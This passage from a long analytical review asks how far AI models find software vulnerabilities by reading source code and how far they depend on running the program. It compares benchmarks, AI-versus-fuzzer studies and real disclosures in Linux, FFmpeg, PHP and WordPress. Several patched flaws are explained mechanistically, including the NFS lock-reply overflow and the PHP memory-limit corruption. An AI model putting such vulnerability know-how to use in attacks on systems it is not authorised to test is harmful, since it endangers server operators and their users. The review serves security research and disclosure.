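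Adding the missing code can cause a different problem. For some multi-function samples, Nie and colleagues ran the program on an input that crashes it and put the functions from the crash report into the prompt. The model never ran anything, but the crash report had already identified the code it needed to read, so those samples are not source-only under the rule set out at the start.

The answers may also have been in a model's training data. Lu and colleagues trained a small model and wanted to test it on SVEN, a widely used benchmark, but 303 of SVEN's 417 samples came from commits that were also in their training data. They could remove the overlap because they knew what was in that data, but outside researchers can't do this for commercial models. When Nie and colleagues tested o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the web server Nginx, both models seemed to use information about how it processes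 request headers that wasn't in the prompt.

Remembering bugs from training probably inflates models' scores on famous ones, but it doesn't explain the poor reasoning. Hu and colleagues added vulnerabilities published after the models' training and found no significant difference in how often the reasoning contained errors. Remembering a bug can also mislead a model. Claude Sonnet 5 cited a known Linux vulnerability when it flagged one kernel function, and it flagged the patched version too.

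Superficial changes to the code also lower scores. Lu and colleagues took 100 Juliet programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and then altered the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. The ten models' average reasoning F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.27 with the plain prompt, and from 0.62 to 0.48 when the prompt named the weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.69 to 0.23 with the plain prompt, while QwQ-32B only dropped from 0.89 to 0.72. Some of the decline may be due to the extra code, which gives any reader more to work through, rather than to pattern matching.

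Few of the samples are known to allow RCE. About 65% of the 851 pairs in Hu and colleagues' full set involve null pointers, memory leaks or other unreleased resources, which usually crash or slow a program and rarely let an attacker run code. Only 28 of the 265 flaws in the project-scale study are command or code injection. The labels generally give the type of weakness but not whether an attacker on the network could reach the flaw or run code through it.

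## Comparisons with and without a running program

A labelled benchmark can measure how often a model is wrong when it reads code, but not how much better it would do if it could also run the program. Measuring that improvement requires testing the same model on the same targets with and without a running program. The security company XBOW did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the OpenBSD bug.

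### XBOW's test with source code and live websites

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, in which software attacks a client's live website, with permission, to find out which vulnerabilities are real. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how the company tests models. It takes open-source web applications with a known vulnerability, freezes each at the vulnerable version, and runs its agents on them. An agent gets 80 actions, each of which might be a shell or Python script that uses standard commands or XBOW's own attack tools. The agent passes only if it finds a validated way to act on the vulnerability, so correctly describing the flaw is not enough.

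In the standard version of XBOW's test, the agent can interact with the live site but cannot see its source code. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 in this version, and 55% fewer when XBOW also gave both models the source code.

Absolute success rates are hard to infer from these percentages. A 42% cut in missed vulnerabilities would raise the success rate from 50% to 71% if Opus 4.6 had missed half of them, but only from 90% to about 94% if it had missed a tenth. Each percentage also compares two models that both had access to the live site, so neither measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities from source code alone. The larger cut with source code suggests that Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is greatest when there is code to read, which is how Ziegler interprets it.

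XBOW then removed the live site and kept the source code. Because of how the company collects its test cases, a reader can find every vulnerability in this set from the code alone. Removing the live site still hurt Mythos Preview's performance more than removing the source code did, and it hurt other models' performance even more.

SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reports that Mythos did "not so well against the source code alone", but also calls it extremely powerful for source code audits. These statements describe different tasks. In an audit, the model reads code and lists likely vulnerabilities, while in XBOW's source-alone test it had to produce a working exploit for a website it could not interact with.

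An exploit can fail because of a small detail, such as how the server encodes a character or which page it returns after a login. A model with access to a live site can see the attempt fail and correct it, but without that access it might identify a flaw correctly and still fail the test. XBOW's result is good evidence that models struggle to write working web exploits from source code alone, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is bad at finding the flaws. Ziegler treats the model's smaller loss as further confirmation that reading source code is its greatest strength.

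XBOW has a commercial interest in this result. Ziegler calls safe interaction with live applications the company's "value proposition" and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The pass rule also suits the product because it counts only validated exploits. But the choice of vulnerabilities works against XBOW. Ziegler points out that many exploitable problems come from configuration, deployment choices, or safe components combined unsafely, and may not look like defects in the application's source. Losing the live site would probably have hurt the models' performance more if the set had included more of these problems.

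The ranking of models depends on which budget XBOW holds fixed. One model may take many small steps where another takes a few large ones, so 80 actions can represent very different amounts of work. Mythos Preview's advantage became much clearer when XBOW counted output tokens instead, but it was no longer the best when XBOW counted estimated running cost, and a cheaper model with more time could achieve more for less money. XBOW also found Mythos Preview's judgement more mixed than its ability to discover flaws.

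### Logic bugs, where running the program may reveal nothing

XBOW's agents could try an attack and see whether it worked. For some flaws, though, an agent can run the program, trigger the flaw and see nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find such flaws.

A logic bug breaks an invariant, a rule that the program is supposed to follow but that the programmers may never have written down. For example, compressing and then decompressing a file should return the original. A library that occasionally returns one wrong byte doesn't crash or touch memory it shouldn't, so AddressSanitizer doesn't detect the bug. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect command injection either, since it breaks no memory rule. When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they concentrated on memory corruption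 because crashes and memory error detectors make it relatively easy to confirm.

Anthropic's four methods rely on running code to very different degrees:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always obeys a rule. As Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, explains, each failure points to a possible bug.
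- In model-assisted fuzzing, the model supplies the checks that stand in for an oracle.
- In symbolic execution, an engine works through the program with symbols in place of specific values, then solves for an input that would take a given path.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the main test, which used 21 known bugs from the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched source code and tried each method three times on each bug. The researchers told it the rule that the bug broke in the "informed" trials, but it had to work out the rule itself in the "blind" trials.

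| Method | What the method itself executes | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | Nothing | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | Nothing | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | The program's logic, on symbols | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | The program, on generated inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

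To score, the model had to submit an input that made the patched and unpatched versions return different results. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers graded them after the run ended. They assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the broken rule. That is usually reasonable, but a model could find a working input while misunderstanding the flaw.

Code review and informal proofs need only the source code, but their scores don't quite meet the rule for source-only work set out at the start, because the grader runs up to 1,000 inputs and counts a success if any one works. The score doesn't penalise failed inputs, so it doesn't measure how many false reports a developer would receive. Allowing so many inputs probably didn't decide the results, because fuzzing and symbolic execution found nothing in the blind trials under the same scoring.

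A bigger uncertainty is whether the agent ran code itself. Grading after the run kept the grader's verdicts from the model, but an agent with a command line could compile a library and try out inputs before submitting them. Anthropic's researchers say models can "produce and then test out hypotheses", which may include such trials. The results are therefore strong evidence for methods centred on reading, but weaker evidence about models that never run anything.

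#### Why the simplest methods did best

Anthropic's explanation is that models are good at reasoning about source code and inferring what it is meant to do. A fuzzer needs the intended behavior written as a check that a machine can evaluate. If the model writes a check for the wrong rule, the fuzzer can trigger the bug many times without reporting it. This would explain why fuzzing found no bugs in the blind trials.

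Fuzzing found only one bug when the researchers supplied the rule. A likely reason is that the other bugs need unusual inputs, as the OpenBSD crash did, and a fuzzer may not generate one in the time available. Symbolic execution should do better with rare inputs because it can calculate them instead of generating them by chance. But each branch can double the number of paths through a program, so 30 branches can produce about a billion paths.

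The symbolic execution score also overstates the engine's contribution. The model noticed all 13 bugs while reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. Antipov's (2026) article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports the 13 without this breakdown, which makes it look as if symbolic execution had found most of the bugs.

Giving the model the rule raised the code review score from 11 to 20. For at least nine bugs, then, the model could follow the code but had either not worked out what it was supposed to do or not checked that it did so. The blind condition is the one that matches a search for unknown bugs, and in it Mythos 5 missed 10 of the 21 bugs even with three attempts at each. The differences between code review and informal proofs (three bugs in one condition, one in the other) could be due to chance.

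Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Opus 5.5 found thirteen and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of this improvement may come from memory. The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, and Antipov reports that newer models remembered some of them. Memory is less of a problem when comparing methods, since Mythos 5 used all four methods and would have remembered the same bugs each time.

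Claude could not have recalled the previously unknown bugs from memory. In macOS, it found a flaw in a Finder helper program that let any local user take full control of the machine. Apple has fixed the flaw. Using the proof method, Claude found more than a hundred errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run in the kernel, and at least one let a local user gain extra privileges. Claude also found dozens of violations of the Rust compiler's safety guarantees, and a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, that let an attacker replace the firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. Anthropic counted another 316 bugs in older versions of the projects it studied, of which 127 were new.

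These results are serious, and most of the reasoning behind them came from reading source code. But the macOS and Linux flaws aren't RCE vulnerabilities, because exploiting them requires an account or a program already on the machine. A remote attacker could use them only after gaining access some other way.

### A model and a fuzzer on the same code changes

Logic bugs are about the worst case for a fuzzer, while V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, is close to the best. Many of V8's serious flaws corrupt memory, causing failures that a machine can detect, and Google tests it constantly with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. V8 runs code supplied by web pages, so a malicious page can use a flaw in it as the first step in an attack on visitors, although Chrome has further defences.

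*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli with BigSleep, the successor to Naptime, from April to September 2026. Both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts on a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, with instructions to review the new commits (recorded code changes) and write a proof of concept for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files bug reports.

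Which system comes out ahead depends on what Groß counts.

| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's first total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerability reports include many duplicates. In one case, ClusterFuzz filed a report in May and closed it the same day, most likely because a developer had fixed the same bug under another report. To remove such cases, Groß counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. He describes the resulting count of 45 to 37 as roughly a tie.

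That result is impressive for the model, since Fuzzilli is a specialised tool developed over years. But BigSleep must write a working test case as well as read code changes, so it is not a source-only system, and its score excludes flaws it noticed but could not demonstrate. The commits also narrow its search, which gives it some of the same help as being shown an isolated function.

The two systems found many different bugs, with only 25% overlapping in the bug tracker. Groß thinks this method underestimates the true overlap. One probable reason is that developers may fix a bug reported by one system before the other can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Project Zero estimated that both systems could have found about 60% of the bugs, and only one could have found the rest. Project Zero recommends using both. It doesn't compare their cost per bug, because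 Google has not tuned either system to minimise it.

An earlier discovery shows how a fuzzer can miss a flaw that a model finds. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as an execution-enabled agent in a virtual machine with debuggers and fuzzers. One target, the GIF-processing library CGIF, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a table of patterns and inserts an extra code to reset the table when it is full. In rare cases this makes the output larger than the input and overflows the buffer. A fuzzer is unlikely to produce the exact sequence required, and even tests that cover every line and branch could miss the flaw. The model recognised the problem from its knowledge of the algorithm, then built an image to prove it. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

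The same researchers describe Opus 4.6's search for bugs in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. The model tried fuzzing and then ordinary code analysis, but found nothing significant with either. It then read the history of changes, found an old security fix, and looked for other places where the same function was still unprotected. This reading led it to a bug, and running the program confirmed it.

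### CyberGym and its rising scores

AI companies often cite the CyberGym benchmark when they describe how well a new model finds vulnerabilities. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The vulnerabilities all come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

In the main task, an agent receives the unpatched source code and a written description of the vulnerability, and has to write a proof of concept. It can also run a copy of the program on an input, read the exit code and output, and try again. To grade the proof of concept, the benchmark runs it on the program before and after the official patch, with memory error detectors switched on. It must trigger an error in the unpatched version and none in the patched version. This stops an agent from scoring with an unrelated bug that the patch did not fix.

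Scores have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best result without extended reasoning was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 went from 7.7% to 22.0%. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to Anthropic figures reported by TechInformed. The increase is too large to dismiss, though some of it may come from changes in the agents' scaffolds and the number of attempts.

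This is still not an increase in the ability to find vulnerabilities from source code alone. The description in the main task can include the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, which someone looking for an unknown vulnerability would most want to know. The remaining work is hard (human experts take about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report), but it is mostly constructing an input, and the agent can correct its mistakes by running the program. An agent that explained the flaw perfectly but never produced a working input would score zero.

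The choice of bugs also affects the comparison, because the set contains only vulnerabilities that a fuzzer found and that a memory error detector or similar tool can recognise automatically. This excludes command injection, unsafe deserialization and most logic bugs, where reading the code might have the largest advantage over fuzzing and running the program helps least.

CyberGym's hardest level omits the description, so the agent has to discover a vulnerability for itself. The easier levels add the record of the crash and then the official patch. The agent can run the program at every level. When Wang and colleagues used the hardest level to search 431 open-source projects, agents found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Agents had already found ten others by accident while trying to reproduce known ones. Execution makes such accidental discoveries possible because a program can fail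 in ways the model did not expect. A model that only reads source code has to recognise a flaw before it can report it.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the whole process, from discovering a vulnerability to proving and patching it, with 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. It therefore includes discovery, which the original's main task largely gives away. But an agent still has to produce a proof of concept, so an overall score would combine its ability to read code with its ability to build and test an input.

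### What each comparison isolates

The four studies vary different things, and only XBOW's takes the running program away from the same model.

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | Access to the source and the live site | The model and the vulnerabilities | A validated exploit |
| Anthropic | The method of searching | The model, the bugs and the number of runs | An input that triggers the known bug |
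| Project Zero | The whole system | The target and the six-month period | A vulnerability that led to a fix |
| CyberGym | The model, and possibly the scaffold | The vulnerabilities and the grading | A working proof of concept |

XBOW's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of execution, but it is hard to give the model an equivalent budget with and without the site. Eighty actions are much less useful without a site to probe, and a model could use them for extra reading or stop early. Requiring an exploit also mixes two effects. Without the site, a model may miss the flaw, or it may notice it but fail to write an attack that works on the first attempt. Glazunov and Brand's comparison with and without Naptime also changed how much the model could reason.

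None of these studies compares the same model with and without execution, on the same target and budget, while scoring discovery separately from proof. Such an experiment would give one model two attempts at the same repository, with the same number of tokens each time, and let it build and run the program in only one of them. In both attempts, the model would have to name the flaw's location and cause. Graders who didn't know which attempt produced each answer would score them all, including the false reports. If the two scores were close, execution would mainly help models prove flaws they had already found by reading. A large gap would mean that models need execution to find the flaws.

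## Vulnerabilities found in deployed software

Discoveries in deployed software can't replace that missing experiment, because nobody repeated the search with execution switched off. They do avoid the problem of memorisation, since, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered. But companies and reporters publish these finds to get software patched or to promote a model, and often say little about what the model ran.

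### Anthropic's scaffold

Anthropic used the same simple scaffold to find all the previously unknown bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe. The scaffold uses an isolated container, with no internet connection, that holds the program's source code and a running copy.

1. Claude ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
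2. Starting with the highest-ranked files, a separate agent takes each one. Its prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability in the program.
3. The agent reads the code and forms suspicions, then runs the program to test them. It can add debugging code or attach a debugger, and it repeats the cycle as often as it needs to.
4. The agent reports either that it found no bug, or a bug with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.
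5. A final agent receives the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes bugs that are valid but would affect almost nobody.

Giving each agent its own file also stops hundreds of them from finding the same bug. The agents need only the source code to rank files and form suspicions, but they use the running program to decide which suspicions to report, so none of these discoveries is source-only under the rule set out at the start. People choose the project and write the prompt, but usually stay out of the search. Professional reviewers check the most severe bugs before Anthropic reports them to the project's maintainers.

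The scaffold works best on memory corruption, where AddressSanitizer can check whether a suspected bug is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. This result doesn't measure how well the model finds bugs by reading source code alone, because running the program had already eliminated its wrong guesses.

A 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg illustrates what the reading involves. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture, and initially fills it with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". The table's entries are 16 bits, but the slice counter is 32 bits and has no upper limit. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535, so the decoder mistakes an empty entry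 for part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

A reader can get all of this from the source, whereas a fuzzer would have to produce a frame with tens of thousands of slices. Mythos Preview found the bug without human help after the first prompt, though it could also run FFmpeg. The bug causes a crash, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities.

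Few crashes let an attacker take control of the program. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the top step, where the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next. Those ten are about one in 60 of its crashes, and some may not be exploitable remotely, because an entry point in a library is not necessarily reachable over a network.

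Anthropic reports working RCE exploits, including one for the FreeBSD overflow described earlier. Carlini and colleagues write that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find RCE vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They don't name the targets of those searches, so outsiders can't check how hard the flaws were to find.

### A 23-year-old overflow in Linux

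Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used an even simpler method on the Linux kernel with Claude Opus 4.6. He presented the results in a conference talk, which Lynch (2026) recounts in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. For each of the kernel's source files in turn, a short script started Claude Code, told the model that it was playing in a hacking competition, and suggested the file as a hint.

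One of the bugs is in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. When a client asks to lock a file that another client has already locked, the server refuses and includes the lock owner's ID in its reply. It keeps a copy of the reply in a 112-byte buffer in case it has to resend it. The owner's ID can legally be 1,024 bytes long, which makes the reply 1,056 bytes, so the server writes 944 bytes past the end of the buffer. An attacker who controls both clients can choose much of the data written there.

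The buffer was large enough when it was added in 2003. Its developer noted that 112 bytes would hold the largest reply the server then stored, and that locking would be added "soon!". Lock replies later went into the same buffer. A reader can find the flaw without running the kernel, by comparing the buffer's size with a limit in the NFS protocol and realising that 112 bytes is no longer enough for the largest reply.

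It is unclear how much code the model ran. The script let Claude Code execute commands without asking for permission, so the agent could do more than read source code. Carlini spoke of "several hundred crashes" that he had not had time to check, which suggests that many of the finds involved running something. But Lynch describes no test in which this particular bug crashed a server. The best evidence that the bug is real is its fix, one of five in Linux that Lynch traced to bugs Carlini had either fixed or reported.

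Lynch reports no attack that ran code, so RCE is an inference here. Carlini called this and similar bugs "remotely exploitable", and an overflow with bytes the attacker chooses is a promising start for an exploit. Lynch first describes the effect as reading sensitive kernel memory and later as overwriting it.

Carlini also tried to reproduce his results with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released six to eight months before the talk. They found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found, though the account gives no exact figures. This is some evidence that the model matters at least as much as the scaffold, since the scaffold was little more than a loop.

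### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how one of them, CVE-2026-109618, works. PHP stops any request that uses more than a set amount of memory. If a request reached that limit while PHP was preparing certain internal data, PHP could leave the data incomplete and later treat it as valid, which corrupts memory.

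Stopping such a request is normally a safety measure. To see how it could be dangerous, a reader has to work out what state PHP is in at each point where the limit might interrupt it, and which code will use that state afterwards.

#### What people already knew

The security company Calif found the first flaw in 2026 and traces the flaw's history in *php2shell*. The last three dates in the table come from Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and Daubois (2026), *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*.

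| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The researcher Stefan Esser finds an earlier remote vulnerability involving PHP's memory limit |
| 2020 | A user reports that long variables can exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind |
| 2024 | An outside audit finds the same out-of-memory problem but does not prove that anyone can exploit it |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its AI-assisted audit |
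| 1 August 2026 | Calif finds the first flaw |
| 17 October 2026 | The first attack attempts appear |
| 20 October 2026 | Screenshots of the flaws and an exploit tool leak |
| 21 October 2026 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

The faulty code was old, but people had noticed at least one of the two bugs before and had not fixed it. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, is therefore only partly right that the bugs prove AI can uncover critical flaws that humans missed for decades.

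The PHP Foundation has explained why work on a fix stalled and restarted for months after the 2024 audit (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Engineers debated several fixes but worried about breaking existing programs, creating new ways to overload a server, or forcing changes on the makers of many add-ons. They also knew of no path to remote code execution, and the few people with the necessary knowledge had other work.

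In terms of the four claims set out at the start, the auditors had a well-founded suspicion of the flaw in 2024. The work in 2026 showed that the flaw was exploitable and provided proof, and it then became an emergency.

#### What the model and the researchers did

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* states that Calif identified a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the cloud security company Wiz independently discovered and reported both flaws. Calif was taking part in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers and open-source projects access to the company's cybersecurity models. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports instead that Calif discovered the flaws and that OpenAI, Wiz and others later verified them. Calif credits all three organisations with the discovery. The difference matters because only independent discovery would suggest that several teams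 could have found the flaws at about the same time.

Calif's researchers contributed a great deal. They had not expected to find anything critical because, in Calif's words, "everyone and every lab" had already audited PHP extensively with AI. But they knew about Esser's flaw from 2004, and the first result came within days of "asking the right questions" about it. They used that result to build an RCE exploit against WordPress, the website software written in PHP, then kept looking and found two better variants.

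The model had a hint as well as PHP's source code when it found the RCE vulnerability. Somebody who remembered a 22-year-old bug had told it what kind of problem to look for, much as Anthropic's researchers did in the "informed" trials on logic bugs. Earlier AI audits had apparently missed the flaws, and the lack of such a hint may have mattered more than the lack of a better model.

PHP's source is public, so the model could read all of it. But building a reliable exploit requires testing it on a running PHP server, so the case as a whole is not source-only, regardless of how much of the search was reading.

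#### Where RCE was shown and where it was inferred

According to Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, the finders showed that CVE-2026-109618 allows RCE on Apache with mod_php, one common way of running PHP. The attack worked over the web with PHP's default memory limit, before any of the website's own code ran. Their analysis of the source code indicated that three other setups (PHP-FPM, FrankenPHP and LSAPI) were also at risk, but they had no complete exploit for those.

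Calif, however, reports reliable exploits for both mod_php and PHP-FPM. If so, the conclusion drawn from the source code was right for at least one of the three setups. This is a small example of exploitability judged by reading code and then confirmed by running an exploit, though the finders already had a working exploit for a related setup to guide them.

#### The official response

OpenAI coordinated the response for two months, while PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes. The response took that long because the fixes required major changes to the PHP engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Wiz, Cloudflare (an internet infrastructure company) and others helped prepare protections before the announcement.

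Some information about the bugs leaked on 20 October, and the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the bugs were real and posted their CVE numbers. Daubois blames the people who chose not to wait for the early release. But attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, three days before the leaks, and Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

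Government officials in countries including the United States and Japan told organisations to install the patch or consider taking their websites down. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, and Sabin lists 4chan and some Wikipedia services among the sites that closed until they were patched. Wiz called the flaws among the most severe in PHP and "arguably in software history". It also said that demonstrating an attack had required an exceptionally complex chain of steps, which helps to explain why the 2024 audit did not demonstrate one.

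According to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, the company Searchlight Cyber had already used GPT-5.6 Sol that summer to discover two flaws in WordPress itself, which it published on 17 July. Together, the flaws let an attacker without an account run code on a default installation of any version released since December 2025. Attackers later installed lasting backdoors on vulnerable servers, which confirms that the flaws allowed RCE. The case is weak evidence about reading source code alone, because "using" a model can mean anything from asking it to read a file to letting it test attacks. It does show that models can help find recent flaws, as these were less than eight months old.

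### A beginner's find and a single bug in curl

In November 2026, Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, found a vulnerability in six hours with guidance from two free AI models (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested looking at WordPress plugins, particularly ones that handle files. Otto chose WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 active installations and lets a site's administrators edit files and run code on the server.

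Following the model's instructions, Otto installed the plugin, opened its source code in an editor and searched for the label that marks functions a browser can call. According to the model, these functions should check a nonce, a token that helps confirm that a request came from the intended page. Without this check, an attacker's page can make a logged-in administrator's browser change the site, a flaw called cross-site request forgery.

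Otto did by hand the work that a scaffold would normally do, finding the code, carrying out the model's instructions and testing the flaw. Otto then reported it to Patchstack, which validated it within 24 hours. Nobody demonstrated RCE, and Otto doubts that the bug will be the next PHP2Shell. A forged request could be serious in a plugin that can run code, but that depends on which of the plugin's functions the request can reach.

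A missing nonce check is much easier to find by reading than the PHP flaws. The reader can look for the check in each callable function, without working out what happens if a request stops halfway. The discovery shows that finding some flaws now takes little expertise, but it isn't evidence that a beginner could find an RCE vulnerability this way.

Mythos Preview is a far stronger model, but it found only one vulnerability in curl, of low severity. A flaw that let attackers run code would be rated higher. The model probably found so little because curl is a harder target. Many people and tools have examined curl for years, while far fewer are likely to have examined WPIDE. The number of bugs a model finds is therefore a poor measure of its ability, because it depends heavily on how many easy ones are left.

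Stenberg reported a record batch of confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in the first half of 2026, so the code still had more than a few flaws left. PHP also still contained two critical flaws after extensive AI audits. When a search finds little, the code may be sound, or nobody may have looked for flaws in the right way yet.

### How often AI finds allow RCE

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports how Google's threat intelligence group compared vulnerabilities that AI probably discovered with other publicly listed ones. The risk ratings are Google's own and cover January to August 2026. The last row is the share left after subtracting the low and medium shares.

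| | Probably found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Allow RCE | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium risk | about 3% | about 3% |

Vulnerabilities found by AI are about twice as likely to allow remote code execution (RCE), but no more likely to be rated above medium risk. If the rows cover the same vulnerabilities, nearly half of those found by AI allow RCE but are rated low or medium risk. An RCE vulnerability can have a low rating if, for example, an attacker needs an account first or few people use the software.

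Google attributes much of the pattern to researchers aiming AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of running broad scans. With or without AI, a team that searches internet-facing servers for ways to run code will find more RCE flaws than one that scans everything.

Selective reporting could produce the same pattern. Google warns that public data undercounts AI discoveries, and people may be more likely to mention AI when the flaw is dramatic. Suppose AI finds 1,000 vulnerabilities and 26% allow RCE, the same share as elsewhere. If the finders credit AI for all 260 RCE flaws but for only 35% of the other 740, the public record will show 260 RCE flaws and 259 others, so about 50% of the flaws credited to AI will allow RCE. Nobody has shown that the bias is this large, but Google's figure doesn't establish that models are better at finding RCE flaws than other kinds.

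A system called Hacktron AI autonomously discovered a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access products that an attacker could use without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. The case shows that AI systems find this kind of RCE flaw as well as memory corruption. The discovery was autonomous in the sense that no human helped, but the system could have read source code, tested a running product or done both.

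### The failures that nobody publishes

Every case so far is a success that someone chose to announce. Schneier and David Lie made this objection soon after Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026, calling the company's examples a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model had wrongly flagged safe code. If it also produced thousands of false alarms, skilled people would still have to separate the real vulnerabilities from them.

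Anthropic reported that its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. These figures measure how well the model rates the severity of bugs that had already survived testing and a final check by another agent, not how often the bugs it suspected were false alarms.

Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of reports it was keeping secret, and promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker. Once a report is public, anyone can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. The fingerprints guard against exaggerated claims of success, but they don't cover failures.

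By October 2026, Anthropic had about 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, a total that could not be inferred from the April examples. About 6,000 had been reviewed, and nobody knows how many of the rest are real. The share of real bugs among the reviewed candidates would be a poor guide to the others if reviewers had started with the most severe or most convincing reports. In April, Anthropic was already sending the most severe bugs to its human reviewers first.

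The delay comes from a lack of people. Carlini held back his several hundred Linux crashes because he refused to send the maintainers "potential slop" he had not checked. Carlini and colleagues expected that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its rules on human review. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide also rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, according to Mascellino, so maintainers had more to deal with.

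OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, reports the result and cost of an entire run, which is closer to what Schneier and Lie asked for. Some agents searched the Linux kernel for possible flaws and others analysed them. Later stages validated the flaws, assessed whether they were exploitable and wrote patches. The run validated 948 vulnerabilities for $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 each. That figure includes the cost of failed searches, unlike the $50 that Anthropic quoted for the one run that found the OpenBSD crash.

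The number includes only flaws that passed validation, so we can't use it to work out how often the scouts were wrong. The flaws are also local, giving extra rights to someone who already has access to the machine, so none of the 948 is an RCE vulnerability by itself.

Schneier and Lie's second worry was that models would do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worst on medical devices, industrial controls and custom banking systems. The later data provides little evidence about this, because Linux, PHP, WordPress, FFmpeg and curl are all popular open-source projects. A commenter on Schneier's blog replied that industrial and medical software is typically so insecure that finding bugs in it doesn't require a model as strong as Mythos. Both views could be right, since a model may understand unfamiliar code less well and still find more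 flaws there because fewer people have looked.

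## Judging exploitability without running the program

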